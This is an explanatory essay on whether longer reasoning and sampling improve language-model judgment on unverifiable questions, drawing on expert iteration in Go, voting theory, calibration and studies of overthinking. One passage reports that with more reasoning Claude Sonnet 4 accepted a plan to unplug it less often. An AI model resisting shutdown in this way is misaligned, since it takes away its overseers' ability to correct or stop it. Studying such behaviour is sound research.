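# Does longer reasoning improve a language model's judgment on questions that cannot be checked?

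## The idea of deliberation as an amplifier, and what makes a question unverifiable

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, developers have offered models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The extra reasoning helps on mathematics and programming, which anyone can confirm by comparing the answers with a key or running the program. It is less clear what it does for judgment on questions such as whether an objection is a good one, how likely a recession is next year, or which of two experiments deserves a month of work. These questions have no answer key at the time a decision has to be made.

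The question matters in practice because AI researchers would like to use slow reasoning to train better fast models, much as DeepMind used search to train a program that plays Go. This works only if slow reasoning gives better answers than the fast model does.

### Chains of thought and thinking budgets

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far once through a stack of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation per token. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of the near future, explains that a model that needs more steps in a row than it has layers must write intermediate results as tokens and read them back, as a person with failing short-term memory relies on notes. These intermediate results make up the chain of thought, the text a model writes as reasoning before its answer. For a multiplication, they are the partial products, and for a verdict on an essay, they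 might be a list of its premises and the objections to each.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart in which accuracy in a hard mathematics competition rose with test-time compute. OpenAI later showed its model o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

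Users can influence how long a model reasons. A thinking budget caps the number of reasoning tokens, while an effort setting (low, medium, high) steers the length more loosely. Neither fixes the amount of reasoning, since a model with a budget of 30,000 tokens may stop after 400. Comparing high effort with low effort therefore means comparing average amounts of reasoning, which is different from comparing some reasoning with none. Many published scores allow neither comparison. For example, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, ran every model at its highest effort level and token limit, so their scores don't show how much the effort contributed.

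Extra compute can instead go into several separate attempts. The user asks the same question twenty times, random word choice makes each chain different, and a rule such as a majority vote or an average combines the twenty answers into one. The two methods fail differently, even when they use the same number of tokens. In one long chain, every step builds on the steps before it, so a late step may correct an early mistake or elaborate on it. Separate samples cannot correct one another. Accidental slips tend to cancel out in a vote, but a vote does not remove a mistake that all twenty samples share. The user can also keep only the best sample, which is easy to identify when the samples are programs that pass or fail tests, but hard when they are essays.

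### The loop behind AlphaGo Zero

The idea of using a slow process to train a fast one comes from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed nearly the same algorithm for their program AlphaGo Zero, which they described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

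AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a board position, the network puts out a probability for each possible move, $p$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. On its own it plays at a glance, with no lookahead. Training starts from random play and repeats four steps:

1. From the current position, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations, 1,600 of them per move in the first training run. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of each line. The number of visits that each move collects then sets a new list of move probabilities, $\pi$, which usually picks much stronger moves than $p$.
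2. The program plays against itself, choosing its moves by $\pi$, until the game ends. The rules of Go determine the winner, $z$, which is +1 or −1.
3. Training adjusts the network so that $p$ comes closer to $\pi$ and $v$ comes closer to $z$.
4. The adjusted network guides the next round of search, and the search gets stronger as well.

The third step minimises one formula:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

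The first term grows when the network mispredicts the winner, and the second grows when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small to help prevent it from memorising the training games.

The search here is an amplifier, a slow process that uses a model and gives better answers on average than the model gives immediately. Distillation trains the network to give at once the answers that the search took thousands of evaluations to find. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes search as concentrating computation on the current position, and training as carrying the improvement over to later positions.

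Silver and colleagues measured how much search amplified the network's strength. After forty days of training, the network alone had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. With search, at five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. The usual Elo formula turns a gap of $d$ points into odds of $10^{d/400}$ to 1, so 2,130 points would mean odds of about 200,000 to 1, which are far too long to check by counting games. For comparison, in the same tournament the network alone was roughly level with AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, had a rating of 3,739.

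The Hex experiments separate the effect of longer search from the effect of better intuitions, which the Go figures combine. Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search of 10,000 simulations per move. The network came to match the search, winning 87 of 162 games without any search of its own. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided version won 97% of its games against the plain one. A plain search with twice as many simulations, which takes about as much time as the guided search, won only 56%. Most of the loop's improvement therefore comes from better intuitions, and these depend on the first round of slow answers being worth imitating.

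The loop can improve the network only if $g$, the average quality of the slow answers minus that of the fast ones, is positive. Anthony and colleagues point out that the next network can gain at most the gap between the current network and the improved search in one round, and training may not achieve all of that gain. If $g$ is negative, each round trains the network toward worse answers, and nothing inside the loop detects the decline. *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (2019) describes the search as using its extra time to adjust, and "ideally" improve, the network's move probabilities.

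In a game, one can check whether longer deliberation improves play. The search follows the exact rules, so its account of what a move does to the board is always correct, and the final result is used to correct the network's estimates of who is winning. One can also play the slow player against the fast one and count the wins. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with their own program, Anthony and colleagues note that DeepMind built such a match into the training loop and adopted a new version only after it had beaten the current one. They left this check out of their own program because it would have taken too much computation relative to the training, and found that they could do without it.

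### From board games to research judgment

Toby Ord set out the corresponding proposal for language models in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers would start with an ordinary model, such as GPT-4o, and amplify it by having it reason at length before it answers, as o1 does. They would then train a new model to produce the amplified model's final answers without the reasoning, amplify the new model in turn, and repeat the process. Ord credits the safety researcher Paul Christiano with the same idea in 2017, and borrows his word "distillation" for the training step.

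Ord says it is unclear whether this would work. The gains might stop early, each new model might need many more parameters than the last, or the engineering might take years. He says improvement in Go stopped when the network alone could no longer get meaningfully closer to the output of the search. He also observes that extra reasoning helps most where someone can objectively verify the solution, and that access to the truth matters a great deal for the training signal. For subjects where solutions are harder to verify, he suggests having a model write many essays, edit them over several rounds, and keep those that score best for originality, importance of insight and lack of detectable errors. But that scoring also relies on judgments that are hard to verify, and if it is poor, the selection will be poor however many essays the model writes.

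*AI 2027* has the same gap. In its scenario, the loop works for years on mathematics and code, because the ways of amplifying a model often rely on some access to the truth. Then the models become good enough at verifying "more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work, and the loop spreads to many other tasks. *AI 2027* assumes this step without explaining how it happens. Even in the scenario, research taste stays hard to train because feedback is slow and there is little data.

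Research taste is a researcher's judgment in open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer, such as which problem to take up, which odd result to chase, or which experiment to run first. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, says it would matter for automating AI research because good taste multiplies what a given amount of computing power yields. That makes it an attractive skill to try to improve through longer reasoning. But we can't test the improvement as we could in a game, by having a slow player play a fast one. When a model thinks for an hour and reverses its first verdict on a research plan, the new verdict may be better or worse, and we can't tell which from the length of the reasoning.

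### Degrees of verifiability

A question is unverifiable if, when someone has to give a verdict, there is no accessible answer key and no agreed procedure for settling it. Verifiability comes in degrees, so it helps to define four points on the scale.

| Position on the scale | Example | What there is to score a verdict against |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | Does this program pass its tests? | The result of running it |
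| Checkable later | Will the central bank cut interest rates this year? | The outcome, once the year is over |
| Ratable by experts | How much does this objection damage this case for utilitarianism? | Ratings by people who know the debate |
| No agreed standard | Is utilitarianism the correct moral theory? | Nothing that all sides accept |

The lower half of the table is close to what Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call conceptual questions. They roughly define these as questions for which we have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of resolution, but on which we can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Questions about free will and the nature of consciousness qualify. The Riemann hypothesis has been open for more than a century and a half, but it does not qualify, because mathematicians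 agree on what would settle it. Whether some chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question either. Many subjects include both kinds of question. For example, whether a given set of axioms for voting rules contains a contradiction is a matter of proof, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

Cooper and colleagues based LMCA, their dataset of expert-rated arguments, on the premise that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, especially when the rater sees the context. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it runs into trouble with infinite amounts of utility. His objection is sensible if Alice has not addressed the problem, but nearly irrelevant if she has restricted her claim to finite cases. A rater can judge this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. Cooper and colleagues concede that their premise is hard to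 justify theoretically. They appeal instead to the practice of philosophy, where few of the large debates have ended but both sides often agree on which arguments matter.

Research ideas range from easy to verify to unverifiable. If an idea takes few resources to try, a computer can try it. In *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), AI systems searched through more configurations of learning algorithms than human researchers could explore by hand. The value of a two-year research programme becomes clear only later, if at all, and even then nobody learns what the rejected alternative would have produced.

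A question that seems unverifiable can also become checkable later. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports on twelve language models that each made three attempts to reproduce an experiment from AI safety research, graded against a list of 14 requirements. The earliest attempts were so far off that there was almost nothing to grade, and at the time the task could have passed for unverifiable. Later models met more and more of the requirements, long before most attempts fully succeeded. This is a reason not to treat "unverifiable" as a permanent label. The example doesn't extend to every question, though, because a correct version of that experiment existed all along, and there is no comparable list of requirements to write for the moral theory in the last row of the table.

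When the correct answer is unavailable, a study needs a substitute measure, and the most natural one is agreement with experts. In Go, that measure would have favored the weaker player. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human expert games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training.

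### Scoring a verdict that comes as a probability

Many verdicts are probabilities, and marking them simply right or wrong is too coarse. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate at which answers are right. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

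Suppose a model gives 80% to each of five events, and four of them happen. Each of the four contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the fifth contributes (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64, so the Brier score, their average, is 0.80 / 5 = 0.16. The model is perfectly calibrated, as far as five cases can show. If it reasons for longer and raises all five forecasts to 99%, it still leans the same way on every question, but its score worsens to about 0.196 only because it is overconfident. If the longer reasoning had instead led to 95% for the four events that happened and 20% for the one that did not, the score would have improved to 0.01. Measuring calibration alone would not capture much of this last gain, which comes from telling the cases apart, because a forecaster who knows only that four in five such events happen and says 80% every time is also calibrated.

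AlphaGo Zero's training also used a Brier score, up to a constant factor. It included the term $(z - v)^2$, where $z$ is the result of the game and $v$ is the network's prediction of it, both on a scale from −1 to +1. Dividing this term by four gives the squared gap between the predicted chance of winning and the result, and the average over positions is the Brier score. Every finished game supplied a $z$, but a rated argument has no such outcome, so the researcher has to measure the distance between the model's rating and a human one.

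## Theory: when more thinking should and should not improve a verdict

Most theoretical reasons to expect longer thinking to help come from mathematics and programming, where someone can check the result. Each depends on a condition that usually holds in those fields but may fail for an open question.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $q$ each time it tries, and the tries are independent. All $K$ tries fail with probability $(1-q)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

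$$s(K) = 1 - (1-q)^K$$

With $q = 0.2$ and five tries, this gives 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, so a model that fails four times out of five on a single try will produce at least one solution about two times out of three, with no further training. The formula also covers a single long chain of thought if each new stretch of reasoning has an independent probability $q$ of solving the problem.

The formula is too optimistic when problems differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them given ten tries at each. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used the success rate on each problem and calculated 61% for the same ten tries, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

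Open questions pose a worse difficulty. The formula gives the probability that at least one try is correct, which researchers call coverage, but the user needs one answer, so someone has to recognise the correct one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so a model can keep trying until a proof passes. Unit tests for programs, and judge models, do accept some wrong answers. Coverage can be much higher than the accuracy of the answers chosen. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 tries to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, picking the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers) raised accuracy at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

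Iyengar derives what happens when the checker makes mistakes. Let it accept a correct answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. A single try is then both correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau q$, and accepted at all with probability $b = \tau q + f(1-q)$. If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, it succeeds with probability

$$S(K) = \frac{a}{b}\left(1 - (1-b)^K\right)$$

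If $q = 0.2$ again, but the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, five tries give a 0.40 chance of a correct answer, compared with 0.67 with a perfect checker. Unlimited tries raise the chance only to 0.43, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the checker accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, the limit is 0.2, the same as the model's accuracy on a single try.

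When a verdict cannot be checked, often the only test is the model's own judgment that its latest answer is good. The value of further attempts then depends on how much more likely the model is to accept a good verdict than a bad one, and on how much harm a bad verdict does. On a set of programming tasks, Stroebl and colleagues applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed the basic tests. They found that the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded the reward for a right one, the best number could be zero.

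### Finding an approach and carrying it out

The formula for repeated attempts also ignores progress. A model that has found the right idea for a proof but not yet written it out is closer to success than one that is starting afresh. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, therefore split mathematical reasoning into discovery, which means finding a workable strategy, and execution, which means turning it into a complete proof. They divide the reasoning into blocks of 200,000 tokens. If $\alpha$ is the chance per block of finding a strategy, and $\varepsilon(\ell)$ is the chance of finishing the proof within $\ell$ blocks of finding one (counting the block of discovery), then

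$$s(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha(1-\alpha)^{k-1}\,\varepsilon(K-k+1)$$

Each term is the chance that the model first finds a strategy in block $k$, multiplied by the chance that it finishes in the blocks that remain. When execution never takes more than one block, the sum reduces to the simple formula, and one run of eight blocks is as likely to succeed as eight runs of one block. When execution takes longer, the long run can be much more likely to succeed. Suppose the model finds a strategy with probability 0.4 per block, finishes in the same block half the time, and otherwise always finishes in the next one. A one-block attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, as before, and the chance that at least one of five separate attempts succeeds is still 0.67, but a single run of five blocks succeeds with probability 0.90.

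Hasan and colleagues tested this on four models and 57 olympiad problems. They estimated $q$ from short separate attempts. To estimate $\varepsilon$, they gave the model a correct strategy in at most 25 words and measured how long it took to finish. They then used these estimates to predict the results of long unaided runs. Given the strategy, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 runs in the first block, and the simple formula predicted its long runs well. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 in the first block and 153 by the eighth. For Opus, taking execution into account reduced the typical error from 7.16 solved runs to 2.87. The method was less accurate for Muse Spark 1.2, which was predicted to solve 78.5 of 171 trials when it split its budget over four attempts but solved 93.

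Judging an argument may have the same two parts. A model may need some time to notice that an objection depends on an unstated premise, and then more time to work out what remains of the objection without that premise. This is a reason to expect one long chain of reasoning to beat several short ones on some open questions.

But the experiment counted a run as solved whether or not the model recognised its correct proof. Hasan and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the proof at the end of each block, and a run counted if any of these proofs passed, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Nobody can grade an open verdict this way. The models' own judgments of their proofs were also sometimes unreliable. A run could end early if the model criticised its proof twice in a row and found no gap. Muse Spark ended 38 of its 171 unaided runs this way without a valid proof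 at any checkpoint, GPT-5.4 ended 22, Opus four and GPT-5.5 none.

### Majority voting

A vote over several answers needs no checker. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet studied the case of $n$ voters who each choose the right one of two options with probability $p$, independently of one another. For an odd number of voters, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

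With five votes and $p = 0.6$, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is correct with probability 0.68. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if $p$ is above one half, accuracy keeps rising with the number of votes and approaches certainty. If $p$ is below one half, voting lowers accuracy because it amplifies the model's tendency toward the wrong answer. With $p = 0.4$, accuracy falls to 0.32 with five votes and about 0.02 with 101.

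In a set of questions, there are usually some that the model is more likely to get right than wrong and others that it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on each question in one half of the set and a 40% chance on each question in the other half. A single answer per question gives an accuracy of 65%, a majority vote of three gives 66.2%, five votes give 65.4%, and a very large number gives 50%. Accuracy rises at first because voting helps on the easy questions, but it soon approaches 100% on those while it keeps falling on the hard ones. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) works out every shape that such a curve can take and shows that it can change direction infinitely often. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions first rose and then fell as the number of votes grew.

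A researcher needs an answer key to find out which questions the model gets right less than half the time, because the votes alone don't show it. If 18 of 20 samples conclude that an objection fails, the model may be right 90% of the time on this question or wrong 90% of the time.

Suppose developers use the training loop borrowed from Go, training a model to reproduce the outcome of five-way votes exactly and then repeating the process with the new model. On a question where the model's accuracy starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.68, 0.81 and 0.95 over three rounds. On a question where it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.32, 0.19 and 0.05. In both cases, the model's samples increasingly agree.

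Asking different models instead of asking one model repeatedly helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. On problems with known answers, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement across models picked out correct solutions better than agreement among one model's own samples. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. By the standard formula, $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$, those ten models provide the equivalent of about 3.5 independent votes.

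When the verdict is a rating rather than a choice between two options, samples can be averaged instead of put to a vote. If a model's ratings are off by $b$ on average and scatter around their own mean with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of an average of $n$ independent samples is $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$. More samples shrink the second term but do not change the first. Suppose a model overrates an objection by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. One sample has an expected squared error of 625, and no number of samples will bring it below 400. Averaging forecasts works for the same reason. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that partly independent errors cancel and the shared signal remains.

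### Evidence and computation

A model that reasons without a search tool can draw only on its training and the prompt. Information theory expresses the resulting limit as the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be the fact in question, $E$ everything the model already has that bears on it, and $Z$ the chain of thought. If $Z$ depends on $W$ only through $E$, then

$$I(W;Z) \le I(W;E)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Random choices of words in the chain don't change this, since they have nothing to do with $W$. If someone has tossed a coin and covered it, no amount of thought will justify a probability other than one half.

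Yet thinking obviously helps with multiplication, where the question already contains the answer. The inequality applies to an ideal reasoner who can draw every consequence of the evidence at no cost. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces mutual information with a measure of what a reasoner with limited abilities can actually use. An intercepted message in code contains the enemy's plans, but it is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. For such a reasoner, computation can "create usable information". *Data Checklist* (2024) writes the idea as

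$$I_{\mathcal V}(\Phi(X) \to Y) \ge I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y)$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of available predictors, $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the answer and $\Phi$ is some processing of the input. The relation holds in many cases but not always, because processing can make information harder to use. In either case, processing adds no information about $Y$.

Go lies entirely on the side of computation. The rules already determine the best move in every position, and AlphaGo Zero's search added no facts about the game. Open questions vary much more in what they lack:

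- **Mostly short of computation:** whether an objection applies to the claim the author actually made, whether three philosophical commitments are consistent, whether an essay uses a key word in two senses, or whether a published result that the model knows already rules out a proposed experiment. The relevant material is all there, and the model has to connect it.
- **Mostly short of evidence:** whether an untried training method will beat the current one, whether a minister who has told nobody of her plans will resign by March, or how a rejected research programme would have turned out.

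On many questions, more thinking can reduce only part of a model's uncertainty. To forecast a recession, a model can use computation to recall how often recessions happen, consider the current state of the economy and combine the two, but only new data can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Suppose that everything the model knows, taken together, supports a probability of 70%. If that probability is right, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), and no forecast based on the same evidence can have a better expected score. A quick answer of 50% scores 0.25, so more thinking can improve the expected score by at most 0.04. If the model keeps reasoning and raises its forecast to 95%, its expected score is 0.27, worse than the quick answer's. A rational reasoner also cannot predict which way further thought will move its probability, so a chain of reasoning that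 reliably moves it in one direction is a sign of error.

It is hard to say whether a question like "Is utilitarianism correct?" needs more evidence or more thinking. Most of the main arguments have been in print for a long time, which suggests that evidence is not the problem. But philosophers disagree about whether a moral intuition counts as evidence at all, so it isn't clear what a fully worked-through answer would be based on.

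### How extra thinking could help by accident

A model that becomes more accurate with longer reasoning may not be reasoning better. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) argues that extra thinking may simply make the answers more varied, so that more of them are close to the right one by chance.

They illustrate this with a model in which answers are points on a line. The language model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\pi$ and variance $\sigma_\pi^2$. The reward for an answer is a bell curve of the same form, centred on the best answer $\mu_r$ with variance $\sigma_r^2$. Write $d$ for the gap between the two means, $\mu_r - \mu_\pi$, and $v$ for the sum of the two variances, $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\pi^2$. The expected reward is then

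$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\, e^{-d^2/(2v)}$$

A larger $\sigma_\pi^2$ raises $v$, which has two opposing effects. The exponential grows because a wider distribution extends further toward the best answer, but the fraction in front shrinks because the same total probability is spread over a wider range, much of it far from the best answer.

To find the turning point, take the logarithm of the expected reward, $-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v) - d^2/(2v)$. Its derivative with respect to $v$ is

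$$-\frac{1}{2v} + \frac{d^2}{2v^2}$$

This is zero when $v = d^2$, so the expected reward peaks at $\sigma_\pi^2 = d^2 - \sigma_r^2$. With $d = 3$ and $\sigma_r = 1$, the expected reward is 0.030 when the variance of the answers is 1, rises to its peak of 0.081 at a variance of 8, and falls to 0.052 at 48. If the model's average answer is already within $\sigma_r$ of the best answer, any increase in variance lowers the expected reward.

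Ghosal and colleagues looked for this pattern in three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with the word "Wait" and let the model continue. The smallest model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. In one example, a model correctly calculated a profit of $70,000 on a renovated house, but after 12,000 tokens of thinking it answered −10,000.

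To measure the spread, they sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and calculated their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. On harder problems from MATH, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while its accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points. With still more thinking, entropy reached 3.0 and accuracy fell to 78.3%, below the model's 83.2% without any "Wait".

They also split the same number of tokens among separate chains and took a vote on the answers. On the grade-school problems, using 16,000 tokens in one chain lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 11.8%, while splitting them among several chains raised it by 10.1%. This is consistent with how voting works, since a model that gets more than 80% of such problems right will reach the right answer more often than not on most of them.

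The experiments support the second half of the explanation better than the first. Spread and accuracy both rose at first, but the same would have happened if the models had corrected some mistakes and become less sure of other answers. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it holds the average answer $\mu_\pi$ fixed, which amounts to assuming that thinking never improves the model's judgment. Forcing a small model to continue past the point where it would have stopped also differs from choosing a higher effort setting on a model that learned to reason at length. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) extends the analysis to newer reasoning models and separates overthinking that only wastes tokens from overthinking that turns right answers into wrong ones. Other researchers have found accuracy falling with more reasoning even when nobody forces the model to continue.

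### Predictions for open questions

If longer reasoning works by giving a model more chances to find something, it should help most when the thing is easy to recognize once found, such as a contradiction between two premises or an objection that the author has already answered. It should help much less when the model has to weigh two reasonable considerations against each other, because there is no clear sign that it has weighed them correctly.

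Taking a majority vote over a model's sampled verdicts should make the result more consistent on nearly every question, but more accurate only where the model already tends toward the right verdict. Greater agreement between samples is therefore not evidence of better judgment, and a developer who used it as a training signal could not tell whether the model was tending toward the right verdict or the wrong one.

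If the information argument is right, longer reasoning without a search tool should help a model more with rating arguments than with forecasting events. Its forecasts should stop improving once it has combined the information it already has, though a search tool should let them improve further. If a study gives a model more time and more searches at once, we can't tell whether the extra thinking caused any gains.

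If Ghosal and colleagues are right about the cause of the early gains, repeated verdicts on the same question should scatter more as the reasoning gets longer, while their average stays about the same. If the model's judgment improves, the average should move closer to the experts' ratings or the later outcomes. To tell these apart, researchers need several verdicts per question at each length of reasoning.

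## Experiments on questions with known answers: overthinking and overconfidence

When questions have known answers, researchers can vary how much a model reasons and measure its accuracy. In mathematics and programming, more reasoning usually improves accuracy. Since 2025, several groups have looked for questions on which more reasoning lowers accuracy, or raises the model's confidence without improving accuracy.

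### Tasks on which longer reasoning can hurt

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, searched for cases of inverse scaling, where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they told the model how much to think, using either a keyword such as "think harder" with a token limit, or the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. In the natural setup, they gave no instruction about length. Instead, they collected five answers to each question, ranked them by the length of their chains of thought, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

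On four standard arithmetic benchmarks, including the grade-school problems of GSM8K, there was no inverse scaling: accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Gema and colleagues therefore created tasks that contained traps.

The simplest task is counting. The model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with one to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right without reasoning but only 85–90% with its longest reasoning, and its accuracy fell in both setups. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest chains to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural setup. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps because it wrote shorter chains. In the chains, models reach the simple answer and then return to the probabilities,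 apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup, R1's hardly changed, and o3's improved with more reasoning.

Another version imitates famous puzzles. In one prompt, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of $n$ people share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Opus 4 and R1 often wrote that the question resembled the Birthday Paradox and started the complicated calculation that the real puzzle needs. They did worse as their reasoning got longer. In the controlled setup, o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractions. Gema and colleagues think this is because the distractions hid the resemblance.

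The task closest to everyday judgment is predicting a student's grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress. Study hours are by far the best predictor in the data, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grade. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. One likely reason is that a model can easily write a plausible paragraph on how stress affects grades without learning how large the effect is. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse in the controlled setup, but Qwen3-32B got better, and several other models showed no clear trend. Adding eight or sixteen students with their real grades to the prompt largely solved the problem, since the models could then look for a similar student and start from that grade.

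The last task consists of 200 logic puzzles in which the model has to combine many clues to work out, for example, which position the designer occupies. In the natural setup, Opus 4, o3 and R1 were all less accurate when their reasoning chains were longer. The models tended to work through the clues in order in their shortest chains, but in their longest they tried one hypothesis after another and rechecked earlier deductions. In the controlled setup, only R1's accuracy clearly declined. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered as its reasoning budget grew. The changes for o3 were mostly within the margin of error, except on the largest puzzles, where more reasoning helped. Those were also the only puzzles without distracting clues.

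Gema and colleagues also asked the models some questions without a factual answer, such as how they feel about a plan to unplug them. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for R1. A safety researcher may prefer one answer to the other, but we have no answer key for checking whether Sonnet 4 described itself more accurately after more reasoning.

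These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since been released. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) applied the natural setup to four other benchmarks. Without distractions, longer chains did worse on two and better on the other two. When the researchers added the kind of distraction that had hurt accuracy most, longer chains did worse on all four benchmarks for every model tested. This extends the result about distractions to more realistic tasks, but it doesn't show whether the newest models would still get the fruit-counting questions wrong.

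### Long chains and hard questions

A model's longer answers are usually right less often than its shorter ones, but this doesn't show that length does harm, because models also reason longer on harder questions.

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. At low effort, a model writes about 1,000 tokens of reasoning on each easy question and gets 90% right, and writes about 5,000 on each hard question and gets 20% right. At high effort, it writes twice as much and gets 92% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right. More effort improves accuracy on both kinds of question, even though at either setting the long chains of reasoning are wrong far more often than the short ones.

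Real models show the same pattern. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers per question from two small models with 1.5 billion parameters each. On the MATH competition problems, one model's correct answers averaged 2,460 tokens and its incorrect ones 6,106. Among answers to the same question, the relationship was weaker, and accuracy rose with length before it fell. It often peaked at the second-shortest of the ten answers, and in one case at the fourth-shortest. The models also did not always detect that a question was hard, and they wrote less on some questions they never solved than on others they never solved.

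Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, made the same-question comparison with larger models. They sampled 20 answers to each question and kept the shortest, the longest or a random one. On three sets of competition problems, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 averaged 83.3% with its shortest chains, 78.2% with random ones and 58.9% with its longest. R1 also wrote more on the harder sets. With random chains, it used about 16,900 tokens per question on the set where it scored 83.8% and about 21,400 on the set where it scored 68.2%.

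Comparing answers to the same question controls for its difficulty, but other confounders remain. The model determines the length of its own chain, and a chain may run long because an attempt has gone wrong. Similarly, patients who spend the longest in hospital are more likely to die, but sending them home early would not save them. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites an experiment by Zeng and colleagues that fits this explanation. Chains grew mainly through self-revision, and the number of times a model wrote "Wait" rose in proportion to their length.

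Hassid's comparison is still useful for choosing among answers without an answer key. A user can start several chains, wait for the first three to finish, stop the rest, and take a majority vote among those three. On the competition problems, this generally beat a vote over all the chains and used less compute. But the comparison doesn't show whether a user should choose high effort over low. That requires an experiment that changes the effort setting and keeps the questions the same.

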